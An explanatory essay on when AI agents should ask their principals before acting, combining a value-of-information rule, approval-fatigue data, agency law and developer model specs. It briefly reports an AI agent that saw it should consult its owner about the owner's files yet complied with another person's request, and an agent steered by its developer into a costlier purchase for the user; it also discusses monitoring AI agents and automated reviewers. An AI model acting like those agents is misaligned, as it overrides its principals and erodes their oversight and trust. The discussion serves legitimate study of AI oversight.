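The olive oil producer can answer a message about one failed buyer in a few minutes. But AI systems that run most of a business may meet thousands of situations a day that their principals never addressed, and the principals would have no time for anything else if they had to answer a question about each one. Lawyers are supposed to weigh the importance of an action against the feasibility of consulting the client. An agent can use decision theory to do that weighing with numbers, although some of the numbers are guesses.

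### The asking rule

Suppose an agent has inferred what its principal would want. Let p be the chance that the inferred choice is wrong, and L the principal's loss if it is. If the agent acts without asking, the principal loses p × L on average.

Asking helps only if the answer arrives in time and corrects the mistake. Let r be the chance of that. The expected loss from a wrong choice falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the principal also pays c, the value of the time it spends on the question, and d, the cost of delay. Asking is the cheaper course when

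p × L > p × (1 − r) × L + c + d,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c + d.

The left side is what the question saves on average, and the right side is what it costs.

This is a simple case of the value of information, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general version to AI agents. The agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and calculates how well its best action would do on average. For each question it could ask, it then simulates the possible answers, finds the best action after each one, and averages the results. The value of the question is the improvement over acting without asking. With one question and one way to be wrong, that improvement is p × r × L. The agent subtracts a penalty for the user's time and effort, then asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts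 if no question has a value above zero. The penalty doesn't include delay, so an agent whose principal takes hours to reply must add it.

In the oil example, p might be about 0.25, since the AI agent in Ellis and Huang's experiment misjudged roughly a quarter of people's choices. If the producer has another buyer at $32, selling at $27 loses $2,000. The producer usually replies within the day, so r might be 0.8. Three minutes of its time at $60 an hour costs $3. If the retailer has a 2% chance of withdrawing its offer during the wait, and the oil would then sell for only $25 a case, the delay adds an expected cost of $16.

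| Decision | p | r | L | p × r × L | c + d | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the oil at $27 | 0.25 | 0.8 | $2,000 | $400 | $19 | Yes |
| Choose a brand of pallet wrap | 0.25 | 0.8 | $10 | $2 | $3 | No |
| Release the suspicious $90,000 transfer, after paying $40 for a hold | 0.3 | 0.95 | $90,000 | $25,650 | $43 | Yes |
| Sell the oil at $27, if the system wrongly puts p at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 | $2,000 | $16 | $19 | No |

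The hold on the transfer is worth paying for because it raises r. Without the hold, only thirty seconds remain and the producer takes an hour to reply, so r is zero and asking can't save any of the $90,000.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the agent's own estimate of p. A system that wrongly believes the producer is almost certain to accept $27 will sell without asking, even though its arithmetic is correct.

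Some AI agents use a simpler test and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. This ignores the stakes. An agent should ask about a $90,000 transfer even if it is 95% sure, but it can go ahead with an order for pallet wrap at 85%. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on a guessing game that mixed low stakes (naming an animal, worth 1 point) with high ones (diagnosing a disease, worth 10). When the penalty for asking was small, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they found. Across several tasks and penalties, it did at least as well as the best threshold in 18 of 20 comparisons.

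The rule measures what a question is worth to the principal, but it doesn't give the agent authority to act. The producer has always set its own prices, so the wholesaler would have to ask about the sale even if the calculation had favored not asking. The rule is more useful for decisions that plausibly belong to the agent, and for principals who are working out which decisions to keep. L should also include whatever the principal loses by not deciding for itself, which will be little for some principals and a great deal for others.

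### Ten thousand questions a day

Suppose the wholesaler grows until its AI systems meet 10,000 situations a day that the owners' instructions don't cover. If the systems asked about every one, and each answer took three minutes, answering would take 500 hours a day, which is a full working day for about 63 people.

If the owners and their managers can spare five hours between them, they can answer 100 questions, and the AI systems should ask the 100 that would save the most. Each question then takes the place of another, as well as using $3 of somebody's time. If the hundredth best question would save $250, the systems should not ask any that would save less. With p at 0.25, r at 0.8 and no cost of delay, the amount that must be at stake before a decision is worth asking about rises from $15 to $1,250.

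Nobody charges the AI systems for this. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the principal's time and attention as an "unpriced scarce corporate resource" and recommends requiring a higher return from activities that use a lot of it. By the same reasoning, each AI system should treat a question as costing $250 even though it sees only the $3. The systems also need some way to compare their questions, because none of them can tell alone whether its question is among the best 100.

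The owners could hire more people. At $60 an hour, 500 hours would cost $30,000 a day, which would be worth paying if the questions saved more than $3 each on average. But the new staff would be agents too and would have to guess what the owners want, much as the AI systems do, so their answers would correct fewer mistakes than the owners' answers would. They would be most useful for spotting errors that any sensible person would recognize.

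It also matters whose attention a question uses. The oil question goes to the producer, which may have no other questions to answer that day, so the owners' overload is no reason not to ask it. A wholesaler that applied its own $1,250 threshold to its customers' decisions would be withholding questions from people who have time to answer them.

### Handling exceptions

Firms had this problem long before they had AI systems. Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) shows why a hierarchy is a natural response when it is costly to match problems with the people who can solve them. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up, so specialists spend their time only on the harder or more exceptional ones.

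At the wholesaler, AI systems would settle routine questions, managers would take the unusual ones, and the owners would see only what the managers couldn't settle. Unaddressed situations are harder than the problems in Garicano's model for two reasons. First, a manager can learn to repair a cooling unit, but no expertise will tell the manager whether to supply a rival if the owners haven't yet decided. Second, a worker who can't fix a machine usually knows it, whereas an AI system can guess the owners' wishes wrongly without noticing that there was a problem to pass up.

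Aghion and Tirole explain what happens to principals who are asked to make too many decisions. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, an agent looks for a good project and proposes it. The principal can overrule the agent, but has to spend effort to find out which project is best for her. If she doesn't find out, she does best to approve the proposal, since her own uninformed choice would probably be worse. The agent then has real authority even though the principal signs everything.

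Suppose the best project is worth $100 to the principal, the agent has a proposal 90% of the time, and the agent's favorite is worth $70 to her on average. If she learns enough to choose for herself 80% of the time, she gets $92.60 on average, before counting her effort. If she is overloaded and can do so only 10% of the time, she gets $66.70. Her formal authority is the same in both cases, and a record of her approvals might look much the same.

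Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where the opportunity expires, a principal investigates for less time when the deadline is closer. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking. An AI system that sends a question five minutes before an offer expires makes a careful answer unlikely.

Overload has one advantage in the model, because busy principals interfere less, which encourages agents to put more effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that the best size for a firm always leaves its head somewhat overloaded. This conclusion assumes that agents try less hard when they expect to be overruled. AI systems may not, in which case overloaded principals lose control and gain little in return.

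### Who pays when nobody asks

An agent that asks less will make more mistakes, and someone has to bear the losses. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, argues that agency law tends to place the loss from a mistaken contract on either the principal or the outsider who dealt with the agent, depending on which of them could have avoided it most cheaply. He leaves out the agent because agents often can't pay or have fled.

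In Rasmusen's model, both the principal and the outsider can reduce the chance of a mistake by taking care, and each should keep spending on care until the last dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. It is difficult to give both the right incentive, because any loss placed on one is taken off the other. Courts can at least place the loss on whoever could have taken precautions more cheaply.

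The principal usually bears the loss when an agent acts wrongly, because the principal chooses the agent, instructs it and can check its work. If a grocer's manager orders too much fruit, the grocer has to pay for it. But suppose a buyer tells a farmer that an agent may buy sheep once wool reaches a certain price abroad. The agent falsely says wool has reached that price, and the farmer sells without checking. The buyer isn't bound by the sale, because the farmer could easily have looked up the price.

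Courts have been reluctant to make outsiders check with the principal every time they deal with an agent. In a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer settled a client's claim without permission, forged the client's signature and kept the $7,000. The court thought it impractical to expect the other side to verify the settlement with the client. Rasmusen also quotes Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1917 that delegation exists to "avoid constant recourse" to the principal.

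The owners of an AI-run wholesaler choose the systems, write their instructions and decide how readily the systems ask before acting. The owners can therefore avoid most mistaken contracts more easily than a customer can, and on Rasmusen's principle they should usually bear the loss. This gives them a reason to set the threshold for asking sensibly. If customers bore the loss, the owners would save their own time by having the systems ask too rarely. The principle is less helpful between the producer and the wholesaler, because the wholesaler is then the agent, and it is a solvent company that the producer can sue.

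### How often a learner must ask

An agent that learns from each answer should need to ask less over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves two main theorems, one discouraging and one fairly hopeful, about whether the agent can safely ask less when some mistakes are irreparable.

Plaut and colleagues model a learner that meets one situation after another. Each time, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances. The learner never observes these chances, so it can learn only by asking. They measure its performance by regret, the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's.

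The discouraging theorem concerns learners that ask about a shrinking share of situations, for example by asking 1,000 questions in the first million steps and 2,000 in the first four million. In the worst case, any such learner's regret approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, which means the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would avoid.

The proof constructs a world in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divides that range into 30,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 60,000. The safe action varies between sections with no pattern, so knowing it in one section does not help in another. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps knows the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time.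 Over the million steps, these small risks reduce its chance of survival to about 2%.

Principals' decisions usually have more pattern than that. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies simple enough to learn. By the two standard measures of a class's complexity, this means a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with situations that aren't too concentrated in a few places. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero. It asks occasionally at random, and whenever a situation differs too much from those it has already asked about.

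The rate of asking may fall slowly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the formula for a million steps gives an upper limit of questions on 10% of steps when one number describes each situation, and on 72% when it takes ten numbers. A learner might manage with far fewer.

Both theorems assume that an action right in one situation is nearly as good in a very similar one. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers the last question as well as the first. Since regret compares the learner with the mentor, a learner with low regret is safe only if the mentor is.

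So the theorems don't show that an AI agent must keep asking at a constant rate forever. A wholesaler's owners probably make credit decisions in a fairly regular way, and an AI system could ask about these less and less. But it should keep asking about situations unlike any it has seen, and many of the situations its principals never addressed are like that.

### Asking early and asking late

Later papers sometimes cite only the discouraging theorem. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites Plaut and colleagues as proving that agents must query at a linear rate or risk catastrophe, which is true only without the other theorem's conditions. The paper itself studies how the value of an answer changes as an agent proceeds with its work.

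Gulati and colleagues gave agents 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information, such as what the user wanted produced or which data to use. They supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent would normally take. The agents could not ask for it, so the results measure the value of an answer regardless of how well an agent asks. The scores below are the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

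| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Data source, tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code-repair tasks | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Data source, code-repair tasks | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through was almost useless. Gulati and colleagues' explanation is that nearly every action depends on the goal, so an agent with the wrong goal soon has a lot of work that it can't use even after it learns the right one. In their example, an agent takes 30 actions to build a table by calendar quarter before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters. In the asking rule, r falls with every action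 the agent takes on a wrong assumption.

According to the paper's abstract, an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The detailed results support this only in places, such as when the agent received an answer about the data source 90% of the way through tool-use tasks. On code repair, a late answer about the goal or the data source was still comfortably better than no answer. Each row of results covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. A third set of tasks, based on office work, was so hard that even fully informed agents mostly failed, and the timing of answers about the goal made almost no difference.

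Gulati and colleagues also found that different models tended to succeed on the same tasks, and inferred that the effects of timing come mostly from the tasks. That may be right, but this pattern could arise just because some tasks are harder than others.

An agent that is unsure what its principal is trying to achieve should ask before it starts. It can usually leave questions about details until it has looked around, since it may find the answers itself.

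### Approving without reading

So far r has not depended on how many questions the principal has already answered. But people get tired as they answer more questions, and the best figures on this come from software developers who use AI agents.

In its older default mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

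In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support a product that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial setting with no code of their own to lose, which might explain why they caught so little overall. It doesn't explain the decline, since they had no more at stake at the start of a session. Testers who clicked through quickly may have seen more requests, which could account for part of the decline.

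If r fell from 0.8 to 0.05, the $2,000 oil question would be worth only $25, barely more than it costs. Each extra question also makes the principal a little less attentive to the others. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewers who tire and found that, beyond a certain point, sending them more decisions let more harm through.

People may pay more attention to questions that give them something to decide. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also much easier to judge than a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users' review of agents' actions contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31,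 the request was uninformative. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, doesn't show the code that the user is approving.

The wholesaler's message to the olive oil producer was better than most of these because it set out the facts and the choices. If it had asked only "Approve sale to alternative buyer?", the producer could have answered faster but would have been much more likely to make a bad decision.

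Fatigue also makes repeated approvals less reliable evidence of what an agent may do next. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. An AI agent that treats such approvals as evidence of its principal's wishes will conclude that the principal is permissive when they are only tired.

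Principals can look for signs of this in their own records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or no longer spend extra time on complicated cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overwhelmed long before anything visibly goes wrong, and that the load grows with the number of agents.

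### Standing instructions

The most obvious way to reduce questions is to answer each kind only once. Suppose the wholesaler's AI systems handle 200 damaged deliveries a month and must decide each time whether to refund the customer or send a replacement. If asking would save $2 per delivery, it isn't worth $3 of a manager's time to answer a question about just one. But a standing instruction that covers all 200 would save about $400 a month, enough to justify an hour of the manager's time.

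When an agent decides whether to ask, it should add up the value of all the cases that one answer would settle. If it applies the asking rule to one case at a time, it will correctly decide 200 times not to ask, and the managers will never learn that the question exists.

In return, the principal must decide in advance, without seeing the facts of each case, and tired people tend to decide too broadly. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any command that used a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. Many of these users probably wanted to stop the interruptions and gave little thought to what else they were permitting.

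A good standing instruction has limits. "Refund damaged deliveries up to $100, until the end of March" covers most cases, and its limits lead the agent to ask again if prices or circumstances change. "Deal with damaged deliveries" would save more time but leave nearly every decision to the agent.

### Batching

An agent can also save its questions and send them together. This interrupts the principal less often and lets them compare cases and notice that several are really the same. Interruptions do more than take up the principal's time. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user who must keep approving actions can't start a large task and walk away.

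Batching increases d, since every question but the last has to wait. It suits cases where waiting does little harm, such as whether to renew a supplier's contract next month. It works badly for questions about goals unless the agent also stops work, because an agent that keeps going may have finished most of the task before it learns what the goal is. Large batches also bring back the problem of fatigue. A manager who gets 100 questions at the end of the day will probably read the first ten more carefully than the last ten.

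### Thresholds by stakes and reversibility

Principals can save their attention for the decisions that matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that AI agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. This is close to the asking rule, with impact as L and uncertainty as p.

Whether someone can undo an action matters as much as the sum involved, because it limits L. If an AI system books the wrong truck and can cancel for $20 that afternoon, the loss is $20, even if the truck cost $2,000, so the system can book first and report afterward. Aghion and Tirole analyze such an arrangement, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal may reverse the decision later at some cost. The principal steps in only when the mistake costs more than reversing it, and she has to notice it while she can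 still reverse it.

Small losses can add up to more than a large one. If the owners answer 100 questions a day and the 9,900 other decisions each lose $5 on average, the firm loses $49,500 a day, even though no single decision comes near the threshold. AI systems make this more likely because a hundred copies of one system may all misread the owners in the same way, whereas a hundred human clerks would probably make different mistakes.

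Anthropic's auto mode avoids many questions by having a second AI system review each action. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people blocked 13.6%. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and it seems clearly better at recognizing obviously destructive commands than a person who has stopped reading. But it has no more access than the agent to wishes the principal hasn't expressed. It can recognize that deleting a company's database is dangerous without any information about the owners, but it can't determine whether the olive oil producer would rather have $27 today or wait.

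The owners could also set aside some of their 100 daily questions for decisions picked at random from below the threshold. Ten a day is about 300 a month, so if the AI systems were getting a tenth of these decisions wrong, the owners would see about 30 mistakes. Most of these questions would not be worth asking individually, but the owners could use them to check whether the systems' estimates of p are any good, which the systems can't establish by themselves.

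## Whether the duty applies to AI agents, and to whom they owe it

If a wholesaler's AI system sold a producer's olive oil without asking, the producer could sue the wholesaler but not the system. Current law treats an AI system as an instrument, so the duty to ask falls on the people and firms who use it.

### Why software can't be an agent in law

Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, only a "person" can be a principal or an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that this covers individuals, organizations with legal capacity, governments, and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. An AI system can't own property or owe money, so it is none of these. Agency also requires the consent of both sides, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) points out that software can't enter a consensual relationship. The wholesaler's owners switched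 their system on, but it never agreed to work for them.

In 2006 DeMott compared such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt thinks such comparisons are out of date because AI systems can now deceive and manipulate the people who use them. That seems right about the technology, but these abilities don't make an AI system a legal person.

Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a price that the airline did not want to offer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and lost. Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try this argument if lawyers and courts talk about software as though it were an independent agent. The argument appeals to companies because it shifts blame to an entity with no money.

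So if the AI system sells the oil at $27 without asking, it is the wholesaler that has failed to ask. But an agent has to ask only if it has notice of the problem, and Kolt remarks that it is unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". A court may be able to avoid that question by considering what the wholesaler ought to have known with the insolvency notice in its computers, much as it would if the notice had come in a letter that nobody opened. It would be harder to decide whether the wholesaler *knowingly* exceeded its authority, which would make it strictly liable, because perhaps no human at the firm had heard of the sale.

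It can also be unclear which firm the duty binds. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous draft conference paper, gives examples. A traveler who tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300 is, at best, an outsider dealing with the airline. But when a novelist signs up with LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch books to publishers, LitAI is the novelist's agent.

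According to the draft, the software can't be LitAI's subagent, meaning a person whom an agent appoints to do some of its work. A subagent must be personally liable to the novelist and must put the novelist's interests ahead of LitAI's. Software has nothing to pay damages with, and it can't consistently put the novelist first because its developer's instructions override the user's. LitAI is therefore responsible to the novelist for everything its software does, and the wholesaler is likewise responsible to the olive oil producer for its own software.

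### Agency law as a design standard

Agency law doesn't bind AI systems, but it is a long record of what goes wrong when people delegate. Desai and Riedl therefore suggest treating it as an engineering specification, a statement of what a system must and must not do.

In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, an employer gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75, and probably has implied authority to do so. Desai and Riedl would have an AI system explain this choice before acting on it. If the employer learns that the system chose the $150 service because the job was urgent and had no price limit, they can add one.

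They also distinguish clarification, which settles the scope of the agent's authority at the start, from confirmation, which comes just before the agent acts. They want researchers to study when each kind of question is worthwhile, because an agent that confirmed every action would frustrate its users.

Software can be easier to restrain than a person. Desai and Riedl emphasize APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another. A bank's API could reject any payment above $5,000, whatever the AI system had concluded, whereas a human clerk with the checkbook could still write the check. But an API enforces only the limits that somebody has thought of. It won't stop the wholesaler's system from selling at a price the producer never approved unless someone has programmed it to check for approval.

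Kolt is more pessimistic about control. Principals usually control agents with incentives, monitoring and penalties. A bonus doesn't motivate a system that doesn't want money, and making it want money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Monitoring finds mistakes without preventing them, and it is expensive when AI systems work at superhuman speed and scale. It is also difficult when nobody can easily tell whether a decision was good, as with many decisions in running a shop. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but Kolt notes that they have the same weaknesses, and that people who trust them may rely on AI agents too much.

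Desai and Riedl reply that monitoring is possible, and accuse Kolt of proposing technical ways to do it and then denying that they work. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since being able to inspect an agent's actions doesn't mean its owner has time to do so. Software can log everything it does, which makes it easier to inspect than most employees. But owners who have time to answer 100 questions a day won't read through a log of 10,000 decisions.

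If Kolt is right about monitoring, it matters more that AI agents ask, because by asking, an agent can bring one decision out of thousands to a human before it takes effect. Kolt mentions a proposal to train "humble" agents, which are uncertain about their principals' goals and so more likely to seek clarification. In the asking rule, this amounts to giving the agent a realistic estimate of p, the chance that it has guessed wrong.

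### When many parties shape one agent

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law fits AI systems badly. The law assumes a principal and an agent, but a single AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it, and the user. The law also assumes that the agent can recognize its own uncertainty and has its own reasons to consult the principal, such as fear of a lawsuit or a bad reputation. An AI agent has no career to protect, so other people have to build caution into it. The standard for judging an agent's conduct then "becomes a design specification", which somebody must write in advance.

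This objection is serious for the duty to ask. A court can blame a human broker for failing to ask even if nobody told the broker to ask in such a case. An AI system will ask only if its training or instructions lead it to, and the situations at issue are ones nobody foresaw.

But developers can train a system to recognize when a decision belongs to someone else without foreseeing each case, such as a buyer's insolvency. Making the system act on that recognition may be harder. Cheong and colleagues describe an AI agent that recognized it should consult its owner before complying with another person's request about the owner's files, and then complied anyway.

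Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, focuses on developers, whom she calls shadow principals because they have a persistent but hidden influence over an agent that is supposedly acting for its user. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350 because its developer has a deal with the seller, even though another seller has an identical one for $300. The purchase is within budget, so the user may never suspect anything.

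The same influence could affect how often an agent asks. A developer that advertises its product as effortless has a reason to make it ask rarely, while one that worries about lawsuits might make it ask about everything, so that the user has approved whatever goes wrong. Either way, the user may not know that the developer has decided how to weigh the user's time against the user's losses.

Cheong and colleagues think that making AI agents loyal only to their users could be dangerous, because an agent that ignored its developer's safety rules whenever its user wanted would also help with crimes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee would keep agency law but rework duties such as loyalty to account for shadow principals, since courts now have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to developers'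 existing training aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A modest first step on the duty to ask would be for developers to publish how readily their agents ask by default and let users change that setting.

### Legal duties for the AI itself

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their article, developers should design agents for high-stakes uses as "Law-Following AIs", which refuse to break the law even when breaking it would advance their principals' goals. AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future systems to identify which laws apply, keep up with changes, and seek help in difficult cases, so developers wouldn't have to translate every rule into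 code.

Suppose such a system handled the oil in Germany. It could read section 665 of the Civil Code, see that selling to another retailer departs from the producer's instruction, notify the producer, and wait. This would partly answer Cheong and colleagues, because the statute already specifies when to ask. But the law often leaves the difficult part to judgment. A system that followed the English cases, for example, would still have to decide whether an ambiguity was plain enough to ask about.

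Penalties are the other difficulty. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so making it liable deters nobody. If the law imposed a duty on the AI, a firm would still have to pay when the AI broke it. Even so, the duty could be a useful benchmark, because a court could check whether the system had done what the law required without first working out which engineer had been careless.

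Cheong and colleagues would rather divide responsibility among the firms in the supply chain. They suggest holding firms strictly liable for certain kinds of harm and requiring firms that control the evidence to disprove fault. This is compatible with O'Keefe's proposal, which concerns how the AI should behave, not who is liable if it misbehaves.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in 2026. It would require consumer-facing AI agents to keep records of their actions and to work under a documented authorization from the user that is limited in scope and revocable. A written scope would at least make it easier to see when an agent had reached the limit of its authority.

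### What developers tell their models

The most direct rules about when an AI system should ask come from the companies that build the models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Askell and colleagues prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because rules often don't cover every situation.

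Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks it to fix one bug and it notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity".

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the *Model Spec* (2025). Its October version tells models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18, 2026 update to the spec that clarifies how to handle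 false premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention clarifying questions, so the earlier rule probably still stands in some form.

| | Legal rules | Askell and colleagues, for Claude | OpenAI, for its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | Restatement: act on a reasonable belief about what the principal wishes | Find the most plausible interpretation, without assuming too much | Fill in details while controlling side effects |
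| When to ask | English cases: the agent can see an ambiguity and has time. DCFR: new information requires the principal to decide | The ambiguity is genuine | The action is sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants |
| Whose instructions count | The principal's | Anthropic's, the operator's and the user's, usually with more trust in that order | The platform's, then the developer's, then the user's |

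The developers' rules resemble the Restatement more than the German or Swiss codes. Under these rules, the model should infer what people want and ask only when it cannot, whereas the codes make asking the default.

Anthropic's rule about ambiguity doesn't quite fit the oil case, where the producer's instructions were clear but had a gap. OpenAI's wording suits it better, because selling at $27 obviously depends on an assumption about what the producer wants. Claude might reach the same result another way, since Askell and colleagues also tell it to respect users' right to decide matters within their own purview. But a developer that wants its model to ask about gaps would do well to mention them as well as ambiguities.

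German law also makes the agent wait for an answer. In a chat, the model waits automatically because its turn ends with the question. A system that runs a warehouse can send a question and keep working, so whoever deploys it should specify which work has to stop while it waits.

The last row of the table shows the greatest difference. In the oil case, the law requires the wholesaler to follow the producer's instructions. But if the wholesaler's system runs on Claude, the producer isn't one of Claude's principals. The wholesaler is the "operator", the term Askell and colleagues use for a business that builds on Anthropic's platform. An email from the producer is a "conversational input", and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information, not as commands. This is a sensible defense against strangers who send fraudulent orders by email. But when the producer replies "Hold", Claude's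 only reason to obey is that the wholesaler wants it to follow customers' instructions, so the wholesaler should tell Claude this explicitly.

These documents describe what the companies want, and only tests and records of use can show how far the models comply. Even if a model complies, the firm using it may not have met its legal duty, so the wholesaler can't defend itself against the producer by showing that its AI system followed Anthropic's constitution.

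### When asking an AI manager counts

Suppose the wholesaler uses one AI system to handle credit and another, which the owners call the manager, to supervise it. A retailer that has never bought from the wholesaler wants thirty days to pay for an $8,000 order, and the credit system's instructions don't cover new customers. The credit system asks the AI manager whether to agree, and the manager replies "Yes". It isn't obvious that asking another AI system fulfills the credit system's duty to seek instructions.

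A clerk who asks a supervisor is asking a fellow agent, because both work for the company. The supervisor's answer counts as an instruction if the company has given the supervisor the right to decide such things. Otherwise it is advice from a senior colleague. The same is true in an army, where a captain and the soldiers under the captain's command are all agents of the state.

The AI manager's position is weaker still. The law treats both systems as the owners' instruments, so when one asks the other a question, the firm is legally consulting its own software. The answer can still settle the matter if the owners have delegated the decision, for instance by telling the AI manager to approve credit up to $10,000 for new customers with clean payment records. If this retailer has a clean record, the manager's "Yes" applies a decision the owners have already made. Asking is also useful if the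 manager has information that the credit system lacks, such as an instruction from the owners last week to give no new credit until January.

If neither is true, the AI manager is only guessing what the owners want, as the credit system would have been. If the two run on the same model, they will probably make the same guess. Gordon Bonas made a similar mistake in the coconut oil case when he asked the seller to explain his principal's cable.

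The constitution treats this differently from the law. When one Claude model directs others, Askell and colleagues treat it as the subagents' operator or user, and therefore as one of the subagents' principals. A subagent that asks the directing model about an unclear instruction has therefore asked a principal in Anthropic's sense, even if no human hears of the question. This works only if the directing model passes on whatever it has no authority to decide, and the owners should explicitly instruct it to do so.

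An AI manager also can't delegate authority it doesn't have. If its own limit for approving credit is $10,000, it can't let the credit system approve $20,000. Anthropic has a comparable rule for people, under which operators can't give users more permissions than the operators themselves have.

Kolt asks whether AI subagents should have to disclose information only to the AI agent that created them, or also to the human behind it. When subagents have questions, it is safer to let them ask a human too, even if they seldom do. If they can ask only an AI manager, and it wrongly believes that it may approve any amount of credit, it will answer all their questions promptly and confidently, and the owners will hear nothing.

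### Which human must be reachable

An AI system should ask whoever has authority over the decision, and that person isn't always at the firm that runs the system. The producer has authority over the price of the olive oil. If the AI system asked the wholesaler's chief executive and she told it to sell, a human would have approved the sale, but the wholesaler would still have failed to ask the producer. Firms that promise to keep "a human in the loop" should therefore specify which person the system will ask.

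Credit is the wholesaler's own business, so an agent with a question about it should ask someone inside the firm. Kolt notes that most principals are firms, not individuals. A firm needs a person to answer for it. For an $8,000 order that might be a credit manager, while a decision to stop selling to restaurants might need the board. An employee's answer is as good as the owners' if the owners have delegated the decision to that employee.

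The model's developer is rarely the right party to ask. Anthropic is the most trusted of Claude's principals, but Askell and colleagues describe it as a background entity that typically won't join a conversation. No one at Anthropic will tell the credit system whether to trust a retailer. Lee's shadow principals can therefore influence an agent's guesses even though they aren't available to correct them.

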